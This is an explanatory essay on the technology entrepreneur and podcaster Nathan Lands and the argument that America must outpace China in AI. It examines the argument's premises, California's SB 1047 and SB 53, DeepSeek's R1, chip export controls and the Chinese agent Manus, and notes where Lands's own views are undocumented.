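# Nathan Lands on the US-China AI race and American AI leadership

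## Who Nathan Lands is and what the race argument claims

Nathan Lands is a technology entrepreneur who founded Lore, an AI holding company with its own newsletter. In the spring of 2024, he began co-hosting *The Next Wave*, a podcast on AI for business. A few of its episodes dealt with the competition between the United States and China in AI, and so with a long-running argument in American politics that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and therefore should not slow its own AI development. This is the race argument. Slowing here means any rule, pause or agreement that delays the building or release of more capable AI systems, such as a law that makes companies test a model for six months before release, or a treaty with Beijing.

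### Lands's career and his show

Lands came to AI from computer games and cryptocurrency. He has worked in virtual goods since 1999 and in crypto since 2011, according to *Meet Your New Chief AI Officer*, the marketing-software company HubSpot's announcement of the podcast. His profile on the startup-jobs site Wellfound, *Nathan Lands*, lists his companies. He was a founder of GameStreamer, a distributor of digital games that raised $10 million. In 2010 he started Gamification.org, a reference site about using game mechanics outside games, which he later sold to a startup called Badgeville. QuickCoin, a bitcoin wallet for sending money to Facebook friends, followed in 2014. It became Blockai and then Binded, which registered copyrights for photographers and artists and which Pixsy later acquired. Lands also studied Mandarin and acted in television commercials in Taiwan while travelling around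 Asia in his early twenties, which gave him some first-hand experience of the region but isn't evidence of a view on Chinese AI.

HubSpot pitched *The Next Wave*, a weekly show with episodes of about 40 minutes, to business leaders as a stand-in for a chief AI officer. Lands co-hosted it with Matt Wolfe, who runs the AI-tool directory Future Tools. Their first guest was Aravind Srinivas, the head of the search company Perplexity. Most later episodes were practical. HubSpot's episode list includes ones where the hosts help build an app in 20 minutes, rank 22 AI tools, and ask a Roblox product manager how he makes thumbnails and edits newsletters.

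Lands was a regular host in 2024 and 2025, the years that matter here, but appears to have stopped at the end of 2025. The last episode with his name on it on Apple Podcasts' *The Next Wave* page is number 90, of 30 December 2025. He presents it alone and demonstrates how he uses ChatGPT to build Lore. Wolfe, Maria Gharib and Joe Fier share the next twelve episodes, up to 25 March 2026, and a February 2026 note on ivy.fm's *Podcasts about Next wave* calls Gharib the co-host. In spring 2026, the blurb on HubSpot's *The Next Wave* still included the words "Join Matt Wolfe and Nathan Lands".

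### What he has said in public

His public output is the podcast, the Lore newsletter and his posts on X, and China is a small part of it. The podcast had run to 105 episodes, roughly 70 hours of audio, by March 2026. The clearest cases of Lands discussing China fall into two short periods. In July 2024, he and Wolfe talked to Alvin Graylin, who argues for cooperation with China, and to Anjney Midha, an investor campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill (later vetoed) that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In early 2025, they made an episode, The Next Wave's *Is Deepseek Worth the Hype?* (2025), about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had triggered a fall in American technology stocks. Six days later, Lands was the guest on The Hustle Daily Show's *Battle of the LLMs* (2025).

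Attributing anything to Lands personally is harder. He may well give his opinion of Chinese AI in the public recordings, but the podcast listings provide only show notes (the publisher's summary and timestamps for an episode), not transcripts. For example, the entry "New AI Models from China", ten minutes into the DeepSeek episode, gives a topic but no speaker or position. The notes to the SB 1047 episode contain the phrase "America's leadership in AI", but it describes Midha's case against the bill, so it isn't evidence of what his hosts thought. Lands doesn't appear in some later episodes with segments on China, such as number 97, which compares American and Chinese copyright.

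There is no known first-hand statement by Lands, in a transcript, a newsletter issue or a post on X, on whether America must lead in AI. His one quotation in HubSpot's launch announcement is about what AI can do for "every aspect of your business". The closest thing to a stated outlook is marketing copy on the directory page *What is Lore Brief?*, which offers his newsletter to "35,000+ techno-optimists". That phrase describes his readers, so it is weak evidence of his own views, even though optimism about technology often goes with a dislike of rules that slow it. (A search for "Nathan" and China also turns up The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, where Nathan is Nathan Labenz, a different podcaster.) For the race argument itself, readers have to turn to people who have made it openly.

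### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Leadership in AI brings decisive economic or military power.
2. China is close behind the United States, and Chinese leadership would be worse than American leadership.
3. American restraint would slow America more than it would slow China.
4. No agreement could slow both countries.

Therefore the United States should not slow down.

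The first two premises establish the stakes, and the last two rule out slowing down. If restraint didn't set America back relative to China, or if both countries could slow down together, slowing down would still be an option however high the stakes. The argument also depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, that losing to China is worse than whatever might go wrong through hurrying. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes that comparison outright in an essay against AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". A reader who thinks loss of control over advanced AI is the greater danger can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

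Premise 1 has a strong version and a weak one. In the strong version there is a finish line, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Whoever crosses it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that nobody can undo. Transformer reports that this idea spread among Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, along with the expectation that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. If they were right, a delay of a few months could lose the race permanently. The weak version has no finish line. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which is closer to market share, something companies can lose and win back. On this version a six-month delay is a disadvantage to weigh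 against other concerns, and the case against slowing down is much weaker.

Some people who take both AI and the rivalry seriously doubt that the race has a finish line. A commentator at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects that if American labs built a superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, much as the United States failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The American lead would then have to be decisive before Chinese labs caught up. Dean Ball worked on the Trump administration's AI strategy, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, but in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons* he compares the two countries to ships on the open sea, heading for a destination that neither can see. He thinks arriving first probably helps, but he would rather call the rivalry an open-ended competition along many dimensions than a "race".

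Premise 2 combines a measurement with a value judgement. On the measurement, American developers lead in frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes China's lag partly to a shortage of compute, the computing power needed to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in a single year. Chinese companies have done better with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The Lowy Institute commentator notes that these models have found customers abroad, including some American technology companies.

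In clips played on the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China second in AI and "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Both statements can be true, but the larger the lead, the more room America has to be cautious, so Bessent's claim is an odd argument for Burgum's.

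People also dispute whether China is running the same race. Its main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and concentrates on getting AI into industry, Transformer points out, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they want to build AGI. The evidence about Chinese plans therefore counts against the idea that the two governments are racing towards the same goal. It is weaker evidence about how far behind the Chinese models are, because a country can catch up without sharing that goal. It is no evidence about whether a Chinese lead would be worse, which depends on what the government in Beijing would do with one.

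Whether premise 3 holds depends largely on the restraint in question. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander grants that the more one expects of AI, the more it matters that the free world gets there first. But he argues that the effect of safety measures on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That is plausible for a requirement to test models, but much less so for a two-year pause. The dispute over SB 1047 was largely about this premise.

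People who make the race argument tend not to defend premise 4, although their conclusion fails if it is false. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that is right, Americans who act on premise 4 help to make it true. Premise 4 is also the one Graylin disputes.

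### Holding some premises and not others

People who agree that America should win often disagree about what it should do next. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls, the US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He warns that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first, a warning that combines premises 1 and 2. Amodei also wants to "pace the frontier", according to Stratechery, a technology business newsletter that considers the proposal unrealistic. The two positions are compatible because export controls lengthen the American lead, which leaves more time for safety work before a rival catches up.

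David Sacks also wants America to win the race, but he takes the opposite position on chips. In May 2025 he cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. He has also argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to make its own. So even if Lands were found to have said repeatedly that America must lead, his listeners still wouldn't know what he wanted done about chips or whether he would accept a safety law.

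### How the argument took hold in Washington

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. A code below the message led to a letter with a five-point plan. According to Transformer's history, American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it meant to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying before the Senate about Facebook's handling of user data, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending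 on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022. Trump kept the idea of a race but changed the policy, revoking Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1, released that same day, as proof that Trump was right to revoke it.

Many of the people who make the argument stand to gain from it. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Midha was a partner, paid for the website against SB 1047 that he presented on Lands's show. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI plan, to support requests that included faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. None of this shows that a premise is false, since how far behind Chinese labs are doesn't depend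 on who profits. Transformer also acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

Interests are a reason to check the facts, though, and at least one claim about China's progress looked doubtful. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The critics have ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which under that name also funded think tanks behind Biden's chip policy. Lands owns an AI company and spent nearly two years presenting a show that encouraged businesses to adopt AI, so he has a commercial reason to welcome fast releases whatever he thinks of China.

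## Regulation and the fear of falling behind: the SB 1047 episode of July 2024

SB 1047 is a good test of premise 3, that American restraint would slow America more than China, because it was a specific restraint with a published text. Lands and Wolfe devoted an episode of *The Next Wave* to it on 16 July 2024. Two months later, Lands's name appeared on a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill.

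### Midha's case and Lands's signature

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Midha, of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), campaigned against it. In the firm's podcast *California's Senate Bill 1047*, Midha and Harris (2024) appealed to listeners who cared about America's ability to keep leading in AI. In an interview with a16z, Midha called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". He argued that large companies have the lawyers and lobbyists to shape the bill's definitions in their favour, while small companies, academics and open-source researchers don't. He wanted lawmakers to regulate high-risk applications and malicious users instead.

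Episode 15 of *The Next Wave*, "SB 1047: The Bill That Could Hinder AI Progress", runs for 34 minutes. In its episode list, HubSpot credits Midha with arguing that companies might have to leave California and that the bill would favour big tech over smaller developers, with consequences for American leadership. The timestamps also list, without naming speakers, the liability of open-source developers (at seven minutes), a claim that open-source AI isn't a national security threat (at 17) and "Chinese dominance in open source AI models" (at 28). Midha is the only listed guest, so listeners heard no case for the bill unless the hosts made it themselves.

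Lands's own view of SB 1047 appears in a September 2024 *Open Letter* to Newsom, which lists him as number 15 of 228 signatories ("Nathan Lands, Founder, Lore"). The signatories argued that the bill would stifle open-source development and discourage investment and small businesses. They also said they supported "thoughtful regulation" if it rested on evidence and made AI safer.

China does not appear in the letter, though a few signatories brought it up in optional personal messages. Rahul Sood, the co-founder of Irreverent Labs, asked Newsom, "Who would you rather win, China or America?" Lands left no message. His signature is good evidence that he thought this bill would hold back American AI, which is half of premise 3, but it is no evidence that he expected China to gain or would oppose every safety law.

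Other opponents made that connection openly. Khosla Ventures' *How a California bill could have national implications* describes the bill as misjudging a race between China and the West over whose values will dominate the century.

### What the bill required

The final bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at least $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions on which another developer had spent at least $10 million. The law firm Pillsbury explained that before training such a model, a company would have had to publish how it would test for the risk of critical harm. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, also lists duties to have a safety and security protocol, assess risks, undergo annual audits and report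 incidents within 72 hours.

Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. If such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held the developer liable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Any slowing would have come from the extra work and from fear of lawsuits, since none of these duties set a fixed delay.

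The warning that companies would leave California is the weakest of the episode's claims. The bill covered any company doing business in the state, so a developer that moved its head office would also have had to give up its Californian customers to avoid the rules. Some companies were ready to move anyway. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, wrote under the veto letter that his company had begun relocating its offices.

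The evidence that the bill favoured big tech is mixed. A research article from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recorded that Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, which suggests they didn't expect to benefit. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting somebody else's model would have had no duties under the bill. But Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at Nvidia who signed the veto letter, pointed out that open-source developers rely on models that large organisations train and release. If legal risk persuaded those organisations to keep their weights private, small companies would lose access to models they build on, even though the bill didn't apply to them.

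The open-source objection was the serious one, but it depended on wording that kept changing. In spring 2024, the text before the California Senate Judiciary Committee defined a covered model by its computing power. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, thought that even an amended version would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible". According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2024), supporters contended that the amendments up to August had largely resolved the problem. Limiting the shutdown duty to models under a developer's direct control helped, since developers can't shut down copies that other people have already downloaded. Midha was speaking in July, before the last of those changes, and some of what he criticized was not in the bill that reached the governor.

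A supporter on the show could also have questioned how new the liability was. Nathan Calvin, who helped shape the bill, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the common law has no exemption for harm done by a computer. Software companies can already be sued, so some of the legal risk that Midha attributed to SB 1047 would have existed without it. Supporters thought the added burden was justified because the danger was close. The Carnegie commentary quotes Anthropic's warning that serious misuse might be only one to three years away.

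Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed at only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, which is close to Midha's preference for regulating applications. Michigan Public (2024) reported a further concern, that stringent rules could burden California's leading AI companies. That concern fits the race argument. The objection about small models runs against it, since a law that also covered them would have imposed duties on many more American developers.

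### Regulation in other episodes

The show had discussed regulation before Midha's visit, and not always as a threat. The notes for Episode 3, on speech AI, released on 23 April 2024, include the entry "Regulation provides bumpers for company behavior". An entry three minutes later mentions the complications and drawbacks of AI rules, and the worry that uncertain cryptocurrency rules cause people building products. The episode has no listed guest, so if the notes are accurate, either Wolfe or Lands gave regulation some credit for restraining companies. The worry about cryptocurrency rules may have been Lands's, since he had spent years in that field, but this is a guess.

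On 28 May the guest was Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager who hosts *The TED AI Show*. The notes near the end of his episode mention delaying regulation to speed up technology and suggest that regulations should "sunset", or expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew them. A sunset clause is a compromise because it accepts a rule now but limits the damage if the rule is a mistake. The same entry continues "engage with China's perspective", which could mean allowing for Chinese competition or talking to Beijing.

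Mariya Sha, who teaches programming on the YouTube channel Python Simplified, appeared on 25 June. Her episode has an entry on open-source AI and national security, but the entry doesn't show which side anyone took. The issue is difficult for anyone who wants America to stay ahead, because people in China can download an American open-weight model as easily as people in the United States can.

On 26 November, three weeks after Donald Trump's election, Wolfe and Lands discussed what his presidency would mean for AI. HubSpot's description of the episode mentions how regulation might affect "America's competitive edge in tech", and one timestamp is labelled "AI regulation may favor big companies, hinder startups". Midha had made the same complaint in July, but this episode had no guest, so it must have come from one of the hosts. It fits the letter that Lands had signed in September, though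 Wolfe may have said it, and the episode notes don't mention China.

### The argument from open models

The argument that safety rules help China is most convincing for open-weight models. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, made this case in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. In *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek's Big Week*, Ng (2025) wrote that many businesses will build on open models, and that if the United States keeps obstructing open models, "China will come to dominate this part of the supply chain". Those businesses would then use models that reflect Chinese values more than American ones. He accused several American companies of exaggerating dangers such as human extinction to get rules that would stifle open source.

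Ng's argument holds even if American labs keep their lead in frontier models, as long as a law makes them reluctant to publish weights and customers can easily switch. Customers had a financial reason to switch, since R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (the chunks of text a model produces), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, its comparable model. California would also have struggled to enforce a shutdown duty or a safety audit against a lab in Hangzhou whose model was already on thousands of computers.

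But Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 four months earlier, so R1 succeeded without an American law of that kind in force. Companies may have held back models because they feared future rules, but they also had commercial reasons to keep their best ones private. Ng may still be right that a badly drafted liability law would make things worse, but DeepSeek's success isn't evidence that such a law already had.

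### What safety rules would cost

In Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much AI safety regulation would reduce the American lead over China. He started from an American advantage of about ten to one in compute, which he considered worth one to two years. He looked at California's later bill, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by Ball. These measures call for the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties and notify the government if so.

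Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. Alexander estimated their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% of training costs for everything. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety campaigners were likely to ask for next. If training becomes 2% more expensive, a tenfold lead shrinks to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8.

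Alexander also considered the possibility that he was wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such rules might accumulate. The table shows the results for those cases. Its last column assumes that each doubling of compute adds the same number of months to the lead.

| Extra cost of training | American lead in compute | Time lost from a lead of one to two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
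| 10% | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Ten rules, each adding 10% | 3.9 times | 5 to 10 months |

For the laws Alexander was discussing, then, premise 3 is true only in a trivial sense. They slow America by about a week and don't slow China. Even the worst case leaves America ahead, although with much less room for other mistakes. The estimate doesn't cover a fixed delay before release. Alexander also didn't estimate the cost of liability under SB 1047, or the chance that a company would keep its weights private to avoid that liability, which is what worried Ng. Safety rules could add little to the cost of frontier training and still discourage companies from releasing open models.

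Alexander does think that regulation can hurt America against China, and his example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It requires schools, hospitals and other organisations that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and to offer appeals. This burdens thousands of small users, and he expects China to compete hardest in applying AI, not in building the best model. This is a problem for opponents of SB 1047 who wanted the state to regulate applications instead. Midha meant specific high-risk uses, which is narrower than Colorado's law, but a badly written rule for those uses could help China more than a safety test at OpenAI would.

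Alexander also gives reasons safety laws might help America in the race. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and better protection would keep out Chinese spies. Modest rules might also prevent a small AI disaster that would lead to much harsher laws, just as the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to much stricter aviation security. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, so they are better evidence for his claim that the overall effect is uncertain than for a claim that regulation speeds America up.

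### SB 53 in force

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It concerns catastrophic harm, including damage of at least $1 billion, according to Project Liberty's newsletter. Opponents had attacked SB 1047 mainly over liability, but they complained that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. So if SB 53 proves harmless, that will support Alexander's estimate for disclosure laws, but it won't show that Midha was wrong about liability.

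There is no known measurement of SB 53's effect on the pace of American AI, but the political argument has continued. In July 2026, David Sacks cited the performance of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to argue against broad regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote, although he accepted targeted measures against particular risks. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights on 27 July, making it an example of the competition Ng had warned about. But the best Chinese open models were already ahead of their American rivals in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. More direct evidence against the law would be a model that an American company delayed, or refused to release openly, because of it.

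## Chinese models and chip export controls: the DeepSeek episodes of early 2025

Premise 2 of the race argument begins with the factual claim that China is close behind the United States. Many American investors and officials came to believe this in late January 2025 because of R1, a model the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released on 20 January.

### R1 and the $5.6 million figure

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working at length before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price, and DeepSeek published the weights. Kevin Xu, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, called it "very capable, very affordable, and very open-sourced".

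The stock market reacted a week later, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value. In *DeepSeek*, Seifried (2025) put the losses across technology shares at $1 trillion.

Much of the alarm was about the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had reported a month earlier, in December 2024, as the cost of training its V3 model. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes V3 as GPT-4-level, and DeepSeek later trained it further to make R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated the figure by pricing about 2.79 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. It used 2,048 chips, so the figure is the cost of renting them for a little under two months.

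The figure therefore covers the cost of renting chips for one successful training run, not the cost of buying them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by csloh in *RELATED VIEWINGS*, thought that it probably also left out salaries, electricity and earlier experiments. The figure is not comparable to the billions that American companies across the industry were spending on data centres, although some people compared the two.

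Still, the run was cheap, and people disagreed about how surprising that was. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that January that the price was close to the trend, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls steeply every year. He put V3 seven to ten months behind American models of similar performance. *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, a commentary on LessWrong, praised the technical part of the essay and noted that Amodei also wanted America to race towards AGI. Someone could therefore see R1 as unremarkable engineering and still think the race was urgent.

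OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of o1, in violation of OpenAI's terms of service. If the accusation is right, R1 is better evidence that Chinese labs can follow quickly than that they can lead, because distillation requires an existing model to learn from.

DeepSeek was also an unusual company, so in January 2025 R1 was strong evidence about the lab but weaker evidence about China. Xu compared DeepSeek to a university research lab and thought it unlike most technology companies in either country. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded it. *DeepSeek unstacked*, a round-up of commentary, includes the view that the company succeeded despite China's innovation system.

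### Three recordings in two weeks

HubSpot published three recordings with Lands between 28 January and 10 February 2025, two of them about DeepSeek. None of the summaries includes an opinion attributed to him. Transcripts could help establish what he said. The podcast app Metacast offers one for the main DeepSeek episode, and HubSpot has put machine transcripts of some autumn 2025 episodes on its site. The HubSpot transcripts don't name or separate the speakers, so a reader would need to check them against the audio.

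The first recording, The Next Wave's *The $500B AI Project Stargate*, is about a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. Donald Trump had announced the plan the week before with OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The episode's description mentions R1 only as a related development. The timestamps list Nvidia's data-centre expansion but not its fall in value the day before the episode's release, so Wolfe and Lands probably recorded it before the crash.

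The summary lists jobs and better health care as arguments for Stargate, and surveillance and the loss of privacy as arguments against it. An entry on a "U.S. Health Revolution" starts at 3:17, followed at 9:17 by two entries on surveillance, one of them also about corporate influence, which cover the time until 14:57. The hosts therefore seem to have spent about six minutes on each side, although timestamps show only where a topic starts. A later entry reads "Mixed Feelings on AI's Future".

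None of the entries presents Stargate as a way to beat China. The worry about surveillance also complicates the second half of premise 2, that Chinese leadership would be worse than American leadership, because people often defend that claim by pointing to surveillance in China. Someone who fears that an American project will expand surveillance at home can still believe the claim, but has to argue that American surveillance would be milder or easier to stop.

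The 42-minute DeepSeek episode followed on 4 February. It opens with R1's biases, which were easy to find because users could read the model's reasoning. Willison (2025), a blog on AI models, quoted a passage from R1 that the journalist Jon Keegan had seen: "I can't reference external reports critical of China." Such a model could spread Beijing's account of events to anyone who uses it. Open weights partly remedy this, since other companies can retrain the model. Perplexity, whose chief executive had been the show's first guest, released a version without the censorship later that month.

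The entry at 4:23 is "Speculation on AI Usage Claims", which could refer to doubts about how many chips DeepSeek had used or to OpenAI's accusation. The next entry is the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power. In AI, if each answer needs a tenth of the computing, demand for chips doubles when people ask for twenty times as many answers but halves when they ask for only five times as many. According to Sherwood News, investors assumed on the Monday that the world would need fewer chips but took the opposite view by Tuesday, when Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those citing the paradox.

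"New AI Models from China" starts at 10:05 and lasts about four and a half minutes, followed by "Mismatch Between Hype and Reality". The hosts then spent more than ten minutes testing the model. They ran a version on their own computer, and the entries after that list limits in designing a game and an "Endless Logic Problem Loop". The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so they probably tested one of the smaller models DeepSeek released with it. Poor results from a small version wouldn't show that R1 itself was overrated. Lands may have suggested the game test, given his years in the games business, but Wolfe could equally have done so.

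The third recording is the most promising source for Lands's own opinions, because he was answering the questions. On 10 February, Martina Bretous of The Hustle Daily Show asked him where DeepSeek now stood and whether it was "really the disruptor it's cracked up to be". The programme's introductory summary describes the model as similar to ChatGPT in performance and cheaper to make, but doesn't include his answer.

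The public record therefore doesn't show whether Lands saw DeepSeek as a threat, an overrated product or both. The episode titles and timestamps fit "overrated" a little better, since the hosts spent more time testing the product than discussing Chinese progress. But a model that disappoints a podcaster who wants help with a game can still be evidence that China is catching up. The public material also contains nothing like Alexandr Wang's talk of an AI war.

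### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

The United States requires companies to get a licence to sell China chips that exceed certain technical limits, and the government can refuse. Other rules cover chipmaking machines, so that Chinese factories can't easily produce substitutes. The first broad limits, in October 2022, covered how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second limit matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave chips idle until data arrives from the others.

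Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that had slower connections but still calculated quickly. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, and its engineers wrote software to make up for the slow connections. Washington restricted the H800 in October 2023. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* explains that Nvidia then designed the H20, with processing power and bandwidth low enough to stay under the new limits. The Trump administration restricted the H20 too in April 2025, but agreed that summer to let sales resume.

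Some commentators took R1 as proof that the export controls had been futile, or had even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek's software for the H800 is an example of that effect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called it short-sighted to conclude that the controls were futile, and RAND rejected the claim that they had backfired.

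The timing of R1 supports the case for export controls. Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally for several months in 2023, and chips keep working after a ban. The stricter rule had been in force for only 15 months when R1 came out. R1 shows that the loose 2022 rule failed to stop a good lab from building a good model, but it is weak evidence of what happens once American labs have moved on to several newer generations of chips that Chinese labs can't get. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but was the ban on advanced chips.

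Later events give some support to the idea that controls work slowly. According to *Dynamic Precision Export Control*, an opinion piece in The National Interest that favours carefully targeted controls, American export rules and supply shortages delayed R2, DeepSeek's planned successor to R1. The article also attributes the delay to Beijing's pressure on leading Chinese companies to use Huawei's Ascend chips. The two causes are connected. Blunt bans would, according to the article, speed up China's efforts to build its own hardware and software, so a control that delays one Chinese model may also help to create a competitor to Nvidia.

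R1 also raised doubts about safety laws that apply only above a certain scale. V3's reported training cost was far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so by that figure the bill wouldn't have covered it. *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, another LessWrong commentary, argues that such thresholds still make sense because DeepSeek's methods would have produced a better model with more compute, and American labs can now use those methods too. This is a good argument if the aim is to regulate the most capable models, and it also suggests that restricting chips still holds China back. But it doesn't address Governor Newsom's worry that smaller models might be just as dangerous.

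Washington think tanks mostly took positions between the two readings. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* argues that the government should rethink the controls because the gap is narrower than people had assumed, but it still expects the controls to limit the scale of China's AI industry. The other CSIS article calls restrictions "a delaying action at best". R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* agrees that containment has limits and argues, much as Andrew Ng did, that America should win in open-source AI.

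The value of a delay depends on which version of premise 1 is true. Holding China back for two years could decide the race if there is a finish line and it is near. If the competition has no end, the delay would bring a temporary commercial advantage, but it would also reduce sales and make the Chinese chip industry more determined.

Lands's view of export controls is unknown. The summaries of the three recordings don't mention them, and no statement by him on the subject has been found. His view can't be inferred from the Jevons entry either, because someone who expects demand for chips to grow has a reason to keep them from China, but also a reason to want American companies to sell more of them.

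### Manus and Seedance

Lands did take part in the episode of 18 March 2025 on Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up. Agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as researching a product and then building a website for it, with little supervision. The episode's title includes the phrase "Everything You Can Do With This New AI Agent". Its notes in HubSpot's list cover building a website, automating landing pages and raising productivity for small businesses. They don't mention China, security or where users' data goes.

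The enthusiasm had some basis. In ChinaTalk's *Manus a DeepSeek Moment*, Dean Ball described asking agents to book a train ticket on Amtrak's website. OpenAI's Operator failed consistently, while Manus succeeded on its first attempt. But Manus ran on Anthropic's Claude and adapted versions of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight models. It showed that a Chinese company could build a leading product partly on an American model, but it is poor evidence of how close Chinese frontier models were to American ones.

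Lands had stopped appearing on the programme by 17 February 2026, when Wolfe and Joe Fier presented an episode on Seedance 2.0, a video model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The episode's title described Seedance as better than OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo. About three and a half minutes covered American and Chinese approaches to copyright and training data. This suggests that the programme still treated Chinese AI mainly as a source of useful products, but it is not evidence of Lands's views.

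Whether someone who wants America to win can recommend Manus depends on what winning means. If it means reaching AGI first, as in the strong version of premise 1, it hardly matters which tool a small business uses to build its website. David Sacks defines winning as the world running on American technology, so by his definition every new customer for a Chinese product would be a small loss.

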